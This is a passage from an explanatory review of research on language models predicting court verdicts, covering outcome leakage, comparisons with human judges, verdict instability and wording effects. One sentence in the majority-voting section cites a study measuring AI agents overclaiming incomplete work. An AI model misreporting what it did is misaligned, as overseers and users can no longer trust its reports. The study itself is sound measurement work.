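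Average accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points without the court's facts, which the paper reports as a relative drop of 7.42%. Having the models predict the facts first recovered 1.4 points. Most of that gain came from cases in which the defendant had submitted no evidence, where average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 54.4%. When both sides had submitted evidence, it rose only from 43.6% to 44.1%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly. Predicting the facts first seems to help a model fill in one side's account more than it helps it choose between two accounts.

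Part of the 3.7 points comes from the court's findings of fact rather than from wording that gives the outcome away. In one case, a landlord's evidence indicated that a restaurant tenant was still in the premises on 7 July 2023, but the tenant's application to close the restaurant gave 31 May as the moving date. The court found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed rent for June. A model that reads the court's facts starts from that finding, however neutrally the judge worded it. The distinction doesn't matter to a litigant who wants a forecast, because neither the finding nor the judge's wording exists yet.

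The size of the drop is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues had no access to the court files, so they used GPT-4o to extract the evidence lists from the published judgments and checked them by hand. A judge's summary of a contract is harder to use as evidence because it omits most of the contract, but it may also make the outcome easier to guess by hinting at what the judge thought. Even the order of the two sides' evidence affected the verdicts.

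*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) tried to limit models to what was available when a case came before the court. It tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama-2, all now several generations old, could predict if the appellant in a Supreme Court of India case would win at least in part. With the facts alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.70. Adding statutes and precedents made almost no difference, adding the lower court's ruling raised the score to 0.72, and adding the lawyers' arguments raised it to 0.74.

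The scenario was less realistic than the paper's title implies. Nigam and colleagues used a program to sort the sentences of finished judgments into facts, arguments and so on, so the model still read the case in the judges' words. The model also received the statutes and precedents that appeared in the judgment, whereas a lawyer preparing an appeal doesn't know which ones the judges will discuss. Removing the court's reasoning from the input was still an improvement on giving the model most of the judgment. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) continued the Indian work on predicting decisions from the facts, and prompted models to say whether the appellant or petitioner would succeed.

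Outcomes are harder to predict from documents that were actually written before the ruling. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* notes that, for the European Court of Human Rights, programs performed worse when they learned from such documents than from summaries of judgments. The comparison is imperfect because early documents also lack legitimate information that the court later considered. A forecast can fairly use more information if the litigant would have had it too. Lera and colleagues deliberately kept earlier rulings in their American data, such as partial summary judgments, which decide some of the issues before trial. Such rulings can greatly change the likely outcome, but both parties know about them.

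### When the model already knows the case

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public writing, including published judgments and the news reports, commentary and later cases that discuss them. If that writing covers a test case, the model may reproduce the outcome from its training data, even if the researcher has described the facts neutrally. This problem is called contamination, and it is why Raina and colleagues used only recent human rights judgments.

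To keep the text from giving the answer away, researchers mainly change the names, use cases decided after the model's training data end, or use cases that nobody has published.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested how much changing the names matters, using passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. For each passage, the model had to choose which of five options described what the earlier case had decided. This tests legal knowledge and reading rather than the ability to judge a case, but it is one of the few contamination checks on models from late 2026. The models clearly know a lot of case law by name. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 53.0% and Claude Haiku 5.5 50.0%, where guessing would give 20%.

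Demir then gave the models the full passage with every case name and citation replaced by an invented one. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 85.5%, and all ten models lost between 0.5 and 5.7 points. Demir infers that the models know much of the case law but do not depend on it. That is plausible for this task, since the passage usually contains enough to choose an answer. But the loss would also be small if the models recognised the passage without the names, which is possible because Demir kept only rewritten passages that stayed close to the original wording.

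It is a bigger problem for verdicts in famous cases. A woman drinks a bottle of ginger beer, says she found a decomposed snail in it, and sues the manufacturer. Any British law student will recognise *Donoghue v Stevenson*, even if the parties are renamed, and will know that the House of Lords ruled for her. Changing the snail to a mouse might prevent recognition, but the more facts a researcher changes, the less certain it is that the court's decision is still the right answer.

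**Using later cases.** A model cannot have memorised a decision that did not exist when its training ended. Ovcharov compared the nine models' accuracy on decisions up to 2023 with their accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine were less accurate on the later decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. The more likely explanation is that the decisions themselves changed, because memorisation should have caused the largest drops in models whose training ended before 2025. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the only two models for which that is certain, lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, while the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 lost 3.0.

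This is reassuring about Ovcharov's benchmark, but it is weak evidence about verdicts, because most of the tasks were to identify the kind of court or document. A model can read those answers in the first few lines, so it gains almost nothing from remembering them. A comparison of outcomes alone, with the same courts and kinds of dispute before and after the cut-off, would be much more informative.

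Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for remembered outcomes in another way. They had Qwen3.5-35B predict whether the petitioner would win in 100 recent US Supreme Court cases, as if it were answering between the oral argument and the ruling. They broke the model's written explanation into single claims and checked when each one first became public. To find out how much each claim mattered, they had the model predict again with different selections of the claims and measured how the prediction moved. This gave them a leakage rate:

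leakage rate = influence of claims that became public after the set date / influence of all claims

When Zhang and colleagues only told the model to respect the date, the leakage rate was 11.7%. A more elaborate system, which searched for earlier evidence and discarded claims that were too recent, reduced the rate to 5.9%. The prediction score barely changed, at 0.818 compared with 0.815, whereas in a similar test on share prices at the start of the pandemic it fell from 0.704 to 0.613. The researchers conclude that court decisions depend mostly on older material, so knowledge of later events adds little.

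But their method can only detect what the model writes down. A model that remembers the ruling can still justify its prediction with old precedents, and none of those claims would count as leaked. The scoring also makes differences hard to see. The score is 1 minus the squared error of the predicted probability, so a forecaster who gave every petitioner a 50% chance would score 0.75. This result therefore doesn't rule out that newer models reached 91% on other Supreme Court cases by recalling the rulings.

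Using cases decided after a model's training no longer protects the test if the model can search the web. Zhang and colleagues also used 827 general forecasting questions that were settled after all three of their models had finished training. They limited searches to pages from before the set date, yet 17% to 19% of the influence on the predictions came from later information. Some pages carry wrong dates, and owners edit pages after publication. The protection is also temporary, because the next generation of models will have trained on this year's judgments. Nor does it prevent outcome leakage, since even a judge who wrote last month knew the result when writing.

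If researchers tested models on real court files that were never public, the models could not rely on memory of the cases. Using files written before the ruling would also prevent most leakage of the outcome. Researchers rarely get access to such files, and those who do may be unable to share them, which prevents others from checking the results.

Invented cases are easier to obtain. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) first tests whether models have seen SARA, a set of tax-law problems, by asking them to pick the option that matches its text. A model that does so more often than chance, after adjusting for any preference for certain positions in the list, has probably seen the problems before. The paper then creates new problems with the same legal structure. This works well for tax law, where the statute and some arithmetic give a definite answer. It would work less well for the deposit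 dispute, because someone would have to decide whether the flat was unfit. New problems modelled on old ones may also be easier for a model that has memorised the old ones.

### Prediction or classification?

Leakage is the main reason many researchers object to calling this work "prediction". *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that studies whose input includes the verdict provide no real-world evidence that AI is useful for predicting judgments. Medvedeva reviewed the available systems in *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* and found that most cannot forecast. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* emphasises that whether a system can forecast depends largely on the choice of data.

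The choice of words has practical consequences. A tenant who reads that a program predicts court decisions with 80% accuracy will assume that the figure applies to her own dispute, which no judge has yet described. If the program reached 80% on judges' accounts of cases they had already decided, she has no good reason to rely on that figure.

But sorting finished judgments is useful in itself. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* had a language model read full judgments and record the results of 32,030 claims, which would have taken lawyers a very long time. That task requires the outcome to be in the text. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* also accepts that a properly evaluated system could play a limited role in helping lawyers learn which features of their written arguments tend to go with poor outcomes. Testing a model on facts found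 by a court can also show whether it applies the law correctly to those facts, as long as the wording doesn't give away the answer.

Ovcharov proposes that benchmarks built from court registries routinely report, for each task, the baseline, the score of a simple keyword search, and the scores of several models after the giveaway words are removed. The first two take almost no effort to produce. The third requires testing both weak and strong models, because the same clue can raise one model's score by nearly 50 points and leave another's unchanged.

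## How do models compare with human judges on the same case?

Courts can be wrong and judges often disagree, so some researchers give the same case to a model and a group of human judges instead of scoring the model against a court outcome. They prepare the materials themselves, so they can change one fact at a time and see whether the verdicts change.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School compared models with human judges twice, both times building on earlier experiments with US federal judges. They wanted to know whether models are "formalist", meaning they only apply the law to the facts, or "realist", meaning fairness or sympathy also influences them.

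### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 32 federal judges spend 55 minutes deciding a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Invented briefs presented one easily understood question of law. The researchers varied a weak precedent and the defendant's personal characteristics, which had no bearing on the law, to create four versions of the case, with about eight judges for each.

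The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points, but not the defendant's characteristics. The experiment could detect only large effects because the groups were small, so the precedent may still have had some influence.

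Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They counted 31 judges in the original. GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent and not to sympathy for the defendant. Students who took the same test had done the same, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran then tried different instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, with little or no success.

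They conclude that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. The sympathy result supports this, because the differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant. The precedent result is harder to interpret, because a weak precedent deserves only limited weight and a strong response to it could be too much deference.

### Which state's law?

The second comparison depends on the difference between rules and standards. A rule, such as the 30 days' notice in the deposit dispute, specifies in advance what decides a question. A standard, such as "unfit to live in", names what matters and leaves the judge to decide whether the facts meet it. Rules make outcomes easier to predict but can be harsh in situations nobody foresaw. Standards let judges take unusual facts into account, but two careful judges may apply them differently.

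Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested whether rules constrain judges more than standards. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, and the right choice depended on where the court was:

- A Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a rule.
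- A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which is a standard. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

If two Nebraska residents crashed in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. The researchers also swapped the two states and made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions.

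Posner and Saran gave this problem to GPT-5 and other models from 2025 in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. The Czech magazine Computertrends reports how often each followed the law:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

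A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, likewise reports that GPT-5 made no errors and that the judges followed the law in just over half of the cases. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

With 61 judges, a score of 52% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 65%. Judges could score about 50% without guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, and so would score 50% across the eight versions. Spamann and Klerman report that judges assigned to South Dakota did tend to apply that older rule. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who always chose the law of the state without a cap would also score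 50%.

Departures from the expected answer were clearly errors in Wyoming, but they may not all have been errors in South Dakota, where a judge has some freedom to decide which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who uses this freedom may only appear to be breaking the law. The evidence that judges followed the rule more faithfully than the standard is also uncertain. The 2021 draft called it stronger than the evidence that the law mattered at all, but the published paper calls the evidence for both claims weak at best.

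GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did no better than the judges, so strict compliance isn't a general trait of language models. The models that scored higher may have been better at telling the two doctrines apart. GPT-5's training data could also have included descriptions of the experiment, since the judges' study was public by 2021. That alone is unlikely to explain its score, because GPT-4.1 is also much newer than the study and scored only 50%.

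The perfect score covers eight versions of one accident. Running GPT-5 hundreds of times would show how reliably it handles that accident, but not how it handles other disputes. The judges had realistic materials, but they had less than an hour and no colleagues to consult. In court, a judge can question the lawyers and ask a law clerk to research a technical point like this one. The experiment is fair in that GPT-5 and the judges saw the same case, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would outperform a judge who had the usual help.

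Models have done much worse when they had to write a whole judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Experienced members of the chamber and judges assessed the answers. On average, the models were 72% correct on the facts, but less than 40% correct in their legal reasoning. The examiners found "cardinal errors" and warned that one model's answer looked legitimate until read carefully. They judged the models against what they expect of a competent candidate, so the study doesn't show how many human candidates would have made similar mistakes.

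### Can models balance rules and fairness?

Posner and Saran's experiments mainly test whether a decision-maker follows the law. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases where following a rule conflicts with doing justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short written scenarios and produced about 50,000 decisions.

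People weighed the legal rule against fairness, while the models mostly considered only one of the two. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Telling them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

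This suggests that the models' apparent formalism comes partly from following the prompt. If a model stops applying the rules as soon as someone asks it for justice, its formalism is not a fixed tendency. The way the instructions are written may therefore affect the result more than whether a human or a model decides the case. Judges also receive instructions, through statutes and an oath, but they evidently don't treat them as a reason to ignore everything else.

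Katz and Zamir also found that giving the models precedents had little effect, although GPT-4o had responded strongly to a precedent in the war-crimes appeal. The two findings may be compatible, because a precedent can change the outcome of an appeal on an open question of law but adds little when the scenario already contains a clear rule that the model is following.

The models also varied much less than people, partly because the researchers compared a group of judges with different training and experience to repeated answers from a single system, GPT-4o. A fairer comparison for those answers would be one judge deciding the same case many times, but this is hard to arrange because the judge would remember the case. If many courts used one model, it would also repeat any mistake in every similar case, whereas human judges would make different mistakes.

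Newer models don't all err in the same direction. *JusticeAxis* (2026) is a benchmark for separating rigid rule application from discretion with no legal basis. It sorts each answer by whether it comes closest to the preferred judgment, an overly rigid one or an ungrounded one:

| Model | Preferred | Too rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
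| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.6 did best, with 93.8% of its answers closest to the preferred judgment. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6 usually erred by being too rigid, which fits the earlier findings. Gemini 3.8 Flash made too few errors to show a clear tendency. The three lowest-scoring models, which anyone can download, more often used discretion that the law didn't support. A weaker model can therefore be less formalist without judging cases better. The scores also depend on the benchmark's view of the right balance between rules and discretion, which formalists and realists dispute.

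### Is strict rule-following a weakness in a judge?

Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a person can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that most people would agree the students were not qualified to be judges. UChicago News reports that Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

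The comparison with students doesn't show that their attention to precedent is a fault. Students also lack experience in assessing witnesses, running a trial and foreseeing the effects of a ruling, and any of these gaps could make them unfit to judge. Posner's other argument is more persuasive. He said that models learn the "official story" of the law, the reasons that judges publish, without access to what actually influenced their decisions. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, the defendant's characteristics apparently affected the judges' decisions but did not appear in their written reasons.

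That example also supports the opposing view. If a judge treats a sympathetic defendant better and then explains the decision by precedent, the losing side can't challenge the real reason. Equal treatment requires a court to decide two cases alike if they differ only in legally irrelevant ways. Rules help because people can see in advance what will count. On this view, a judge who thinks a rule is unjust should apply it and leave its repeal to the legislature.

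The deposit dispute shows where each view is stronger. Suppose the tenant telephoned instead of writing, the landlord admits it, and everyone agrees that the flat was unfit. A formalist judge lets the landlord keep the deposit. A realist might return it to the tenant because the written complaint was required to make sure the landlord knew, and he did. That result seems fairer to this tenant. But another tenant who telephoned may come before a stricter judge and lose, and landlords can no longer rely on the words of the rule. The lenient verdict, even if humane, is a legal error because the rule has no exception for telephone calls.

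Suppose instead that the tenant emailed, and the question is whether 12°C made the flat unfit. The judge has to use discretion. If fitness depends on who lives in the flat, the judge can reasonably consider the tenant's newborn baby, but not how likeable the tenant is or how rude the landlord was, because these have nothing to do with the cold. A model would therefore be right to ignore the landlord's rudeness, but too rigid if it also ignored the baby.

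This distinction makes it hard to defend all the judges' departures from the law as wisdom. The war-crimes appeal was designed so that the defendant's personal characteristics were irrelevant. In South Dakota, the law called for a flexible standard, but some judges followed a rigid rule and applied the law of the place of the accident, which is hardly softening the law to reach a fair result. The awards of full compensation fit Posner and Saran's argument better, since a judge might well think it unfair to cap an injured person's damages. But the experiment can't show whether those judges departed from the law deliberately or misunderstood it.

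In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen dispute the related claim that judges could make their rulings more objective by using language models as evidence of what legal texts mean. Consistency alone wouldn't support that claim, since a model can be consistently wrong.

### Questions on which people disagree

Many standards depend on what is reasonable, and people's views on that vary widely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about reasonableness with people's answers in surveys. The difference between the two was statistically significant on 23 questions, but very large on only four. The models' answers were often within the normal range of human opinion, but they varied much less than people's, so they gave little indication of how wide that range was.

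When asked how much notice a landlord should give, most models answered 24, presumably meaning hours. That figure is common in landlord and tenant law, so the models may have recalled an existing rule instead of making the judgment the question asked for. In the deposit dispute, several models might all answer that 12°C is unfit. The tenant could take this agreement as a sign that she will win, even if a group of human judges would have been divided.

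A model's answer can also be about as far from the average human answer as a typical person's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports an earlier study in which GPT-4.1 differed from the average human answer by 19.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 24.1. The typical respondent differed from that average by 21 to 23 points. For learning what people in general thought, asking one of these models was therefore about as informative as asking one more person.

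Models did better on criminal sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The paper suggests that models with suitable instructions can give more accurate sentences than judges.

The result is good evidence that the models' sentences were moderate by the judges' own standards, but weaker evidence that they were accurate. Suppose five judges impose 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years for the same crime. Their average is 4 years, and they deviate from it by 1.2 years on average. A model that always proposes 5 years deviates by only 1 year, so it does better than the judges on this measure. Sentences for that crime would no longer depend on which judge heard the case, but each would be a year longer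 than the judges' average.

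## Does a model give the same verdict when asked again?

The simplest test of consistency is to send a model the same text several times and check whether it names the same winner each time. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme did this with 500 legal questions in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*.

Each question comes from a decision of a US federal Court of Appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, in which one judge dissented. A split decision is a reasonable but imperfect sign of a hard question. The judges had read the same briefs and still disagreed about who should win, but a judge may dissent because of a general legal philosophy, and a unanimous panel may also have found its case difficult.

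The researchers left out cases under state law, very long decisions, and very short ones, which tend to depend on simple procedural points. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each remaining case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. They told it to change the names of people and companies, make the two sides equally strong, and give no hint of the result.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of late 2024, then answered each question 20 times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and chose the other available settings to reduce randomness too. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 verdicts differed from the rest.

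| Model | Questions with varying verdicts | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and its verdicts varied on 14 (28%). Its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

The models were mostly unstable on different questions, though all three were unstable on 24, about twice as many as one would expect if their instability were unrelated. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results and found no unsound analysis. The answers gave different weight to the same arguments. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models found that it did in some runs but not in others. The phrase "unfit to live in" leaves similar room for judgment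 in the deposit dispute. A tenant who got the unfavourable answer might find nothing wrong with its reasoning, and she would not know that asking again could produce a favourable one.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the courts slightly more often than chance, and Gemini 1.5 less often, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The margin is that small only if the 10,000 calls to each model count as separate tests, but they were 500 questions asked 20 times each. If each question counts as one test, the margin is about four points, and none of the three scores is clearly different from chance.

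The models agreed with one another much more often, in 70% to 79% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that o1's summaries may have favoured one side despite its instructions, or that similar training leads models to similar answers. If the summaries were slanted, the accuracy figures are a weaker measure of the models' judgment, because the courts decided on the full record.

### What 20 identical answers show

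Suppose that a model finds for the tenant in 95% of calls. Two calls disagree if one favours the tenant and the other the landlord, in either order, so the probability is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The probability that 20 calls all favour the tenant is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 36%. The same calculation for other models, assuming that the calls are independent, gives these results:

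| Share of calls for the favoured side | Two calls disagree | 20 calls all agree | Majority of five calls picks the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 12% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 0.1% | 84% |
| 60% | 48% | under 0.1% | 68% |

If a model gives one verdict on a question 95% of the time, a test with 20 calls will miss the instability on about a third of such questions, and a test with five calls will miss it on about three quarters. Tests with more calls find more unstable questions, so studies that used different numbers of calls are hard to compare.

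Two calls would also disagree less often than that share might suggest. Gemini 1.5 was unstable on half of the questions, but two calls would have disagreed on between 5% and 27% of all the questions, depending on how the 20 verdicts on each unstable question were divided. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous verdicts.

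### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of the 500 questions on newer models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) has the closest substitute, a test on 15 split decisions, five of them from the same data set. In calls without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave their usual verdict 89% to 97% of the time. This is not clearly better than Claude 3.5, which must have averaged at least 94.7% on the 500 questions, although the inputs and settings were different.

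Models change their answers less often when the questions have clear answers. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) asked 12 model set-ups 427 questions about venture-financing documents, repeating each question 20 times. Ten of the set-ups, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, changed their answers on only 1% to 7% of the questions, even at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness that the settings in the legal study were meant to remove. The other two, both very small models, changed theirs on 31% and 38%. The use of newer models may explain part of the contrast with the legal results, but the ten larger set-ups also answered at least 94% of the questions correctly, so there was little uncertainty for repeated questioning to reveal.

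Current models still differ in how consistently they give the same verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to Korean support conversations three times each. Agreement between the runs was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared human judges' decisions about whether to release defendants on a personal bond, using pairs of similar but not identical cases. Most judges made the same decision in 60% to 80% of the pairs. Similar cases can differ in ways that justify different decisions, so this doesn't show that judges are less consistent than models.

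### Why identical requests produce different answers

At temperature 0, a model should always produce the same output for the same input, but it doesn't always do so. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only suggest possible causes, because companies keep the details of their systems private. They listed the order in which a computer adds numbers, slight differences in hardware between servers, and the division of work among processors whose load varies.

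The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result because the computer rounds as it goes. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 after adding each 4, so it ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions, and different hardware or a different division of work can change their order.

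Later work points to server load as the main cause. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that server load, and therefore the number of requests processed together, varies unpredictably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of this batch affects how the server splits up its sums. The same case can therefore produce different rounding errors at busy and quiet times. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't choose which batch their request joins. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined requests sent one at a time and found that reusing stored work from an earlier request can also change the calculation.

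Most of these errors are harmless because one word is far more probable than the others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A long legal analysis may involve many close choices between words. If the model calls the cold in the flat "serious" in one run and "temporary" in another, the rest of the analysis builds on that word, and the verdict may change. This is a plausible explanation for flips in close cases, though none of these studies traced a legal verdict to a rounding error.

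Providers could run the calculations in a fixed order, but this can slow the system down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. With perfect repeatability, the tenant would get the same verdict every time she sent the same text, but an extra comma might still change the verdict in a close case.

### Repeated calls as a control

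Some of the verdicts that change after a rewording might have changed anyway. Suppose rewording changes 30 of 200 verdicts, but sending the original text twice changes 19. Only the difference of 11, or 5.5% of the cases, is evidence that the wording mattered. The same comparison applies to reordering the arguments.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models that graded other texts. They measured how often each model gave the same answer after the instructions were reworded, then subtracted how often it gave the same answer when the instructions were identical. When the models rated the coherence of summaries, Llama 3 8B repeated its rating in 67% of cases after rewording, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 62%. On identical instructions, Llama repeated its rating every time, but DeepSeek did so only 67% of the time. The difference is therefore 33 percentage points for Llama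 and only 5 for DeepSeek, which looks robust largely because it was already inconsistent. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when agreement on identical instructions is below 90%.

A little algebra shows why subtraction can understate an effect. Let *p* be the share of calls that favour the tenant with the original text, and *q* the share with the reworded text. The flip rate between the versions is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average flip rate within each version leaves:

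excess flip rate = (*p* − *q*)²

If rewording lowers the share of verdicts for the tenant from 95% to 75%, the excess is only 4 percentage points, although her chance of a favourable verdict has fallen by 20 points. A better test would run the model many times on each version and compare the two shares directly.

Comparing total scores across repeated runs of a test can miss changes in individual verdicts, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two models had given the better answer to each of 50 prompts, and repeated this ten times at temperature 0. The same model won overall every time, but Gemini's verdicts varied on 20% of the prompts.

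### Does majority voting help?

One remedy is to ask several times and take the most frequent verdict. This works well when the model strongly favours one verdict. If it gives that verdict 95% of the time, the majority of five calls will match it 99.9% of the time. If it gives the verdict only 60% of the time, the majority will match it just 68% of the time, so voting leaves the most randomness in cases where the model is most evenly split.

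Taking the majority of several verdicts makes little difference when a model is already consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 pieces of incomplete work by AI agents, eight times each, to decide whether the agents had been open about the gaps. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

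Voting can't correct an error that the model makes consistently, and it can discard an occasional correct answer. Suppose the law favours the tenant, but the model finds for the landlord in 95% of calls. A single call is right 5% of the time, while a majority of five is right about 0.1% of the time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found such persistent errors in a test on contracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 of 30 items, and four of those 25 answers were wrong. Claude 3.5 had earlier matched the courts about as often as a coin toss would, although it gave 20 identical verdicts on 89.4% of the split decisions, where voting would have changed nothing.

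Combining different models could remove errors that only one of them makes, but it works poorly if the models share their mistakes. The high agreement among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 is a reason for caution about combining them. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

In a hard case, the vote count can be more useful than the majority verdict alone. If 14 calls favour the tenant and 6 favour the landlord, the tenant learns that the model's verdict depends partly on chance. But the count doesn't mean she has a 70% chance of winning in court, because it measures how much the model's answers vary, not how often they are right.

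## Does rewording the case change the verdict?

Two tenants with the same dispute would describe it in different words. A model's verdict should survive such differences, because the winner depends on what happened and on the law. Researchers test this with three kinds of change, which might look like this in the deposit dispute:

- Rewording the facts: the tenant's email reports that "the radiators have stopped working" instead of that the heating has failed.
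- Rewording the question: the user asks "May the landlord keep the deposit?" instead of "Must the landlord return the deposit?" The answer should switch between yes and no, but the winner should stay the same.
- Altering an irrelevant detail: the tenant is a man instead of a woman.

Other rewordings look just as harmless but change the correct verdict. For example, "the tenant emailed the landlord on 2 March" might become "the tenant let the landlord know on 2 March". The rule requires a written complaint, and the second version no longer shows that there was one. A model that now finds for the landlord is responding correctly to that difference.

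*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes to Chinese criminal cases by whether they are legally relevant. A paraphrase or a detail about the defendant's wealth should not change the verdict, but a change in the defendant's intent may require a different one.

### Rewording the question

US judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking what ordinary people would take its words to mean. In two recent cases, the federal judge Kevin Newsom put that question to language models, reasoning that they had learned from a huge range of everyday writing. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Not ready for the bench*) tested whether the models' answers depend on how the question is worded.

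The study used 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. The model has to say whether the policy covers the device, which depends on whether it is an "accessory". This is only one step in deciding a case, much like deciding whether a flat at 12°C is "unfit".

The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario, using nine forms of the question. The table shows how often each form produced the minority answer, which is the answer the model gave less often across the nine forms for that scenario. The maximum for each form is 2,070, the number of combinations of model and scenario.

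| Question, shortened | Minority answers |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 188 |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 275 |
| Is he not covered? | 489 |
| Choose: A. Not covered. B. Covered. | 493 |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 501 |
| Choose: A. Covered. B. Not covered. | 809 |
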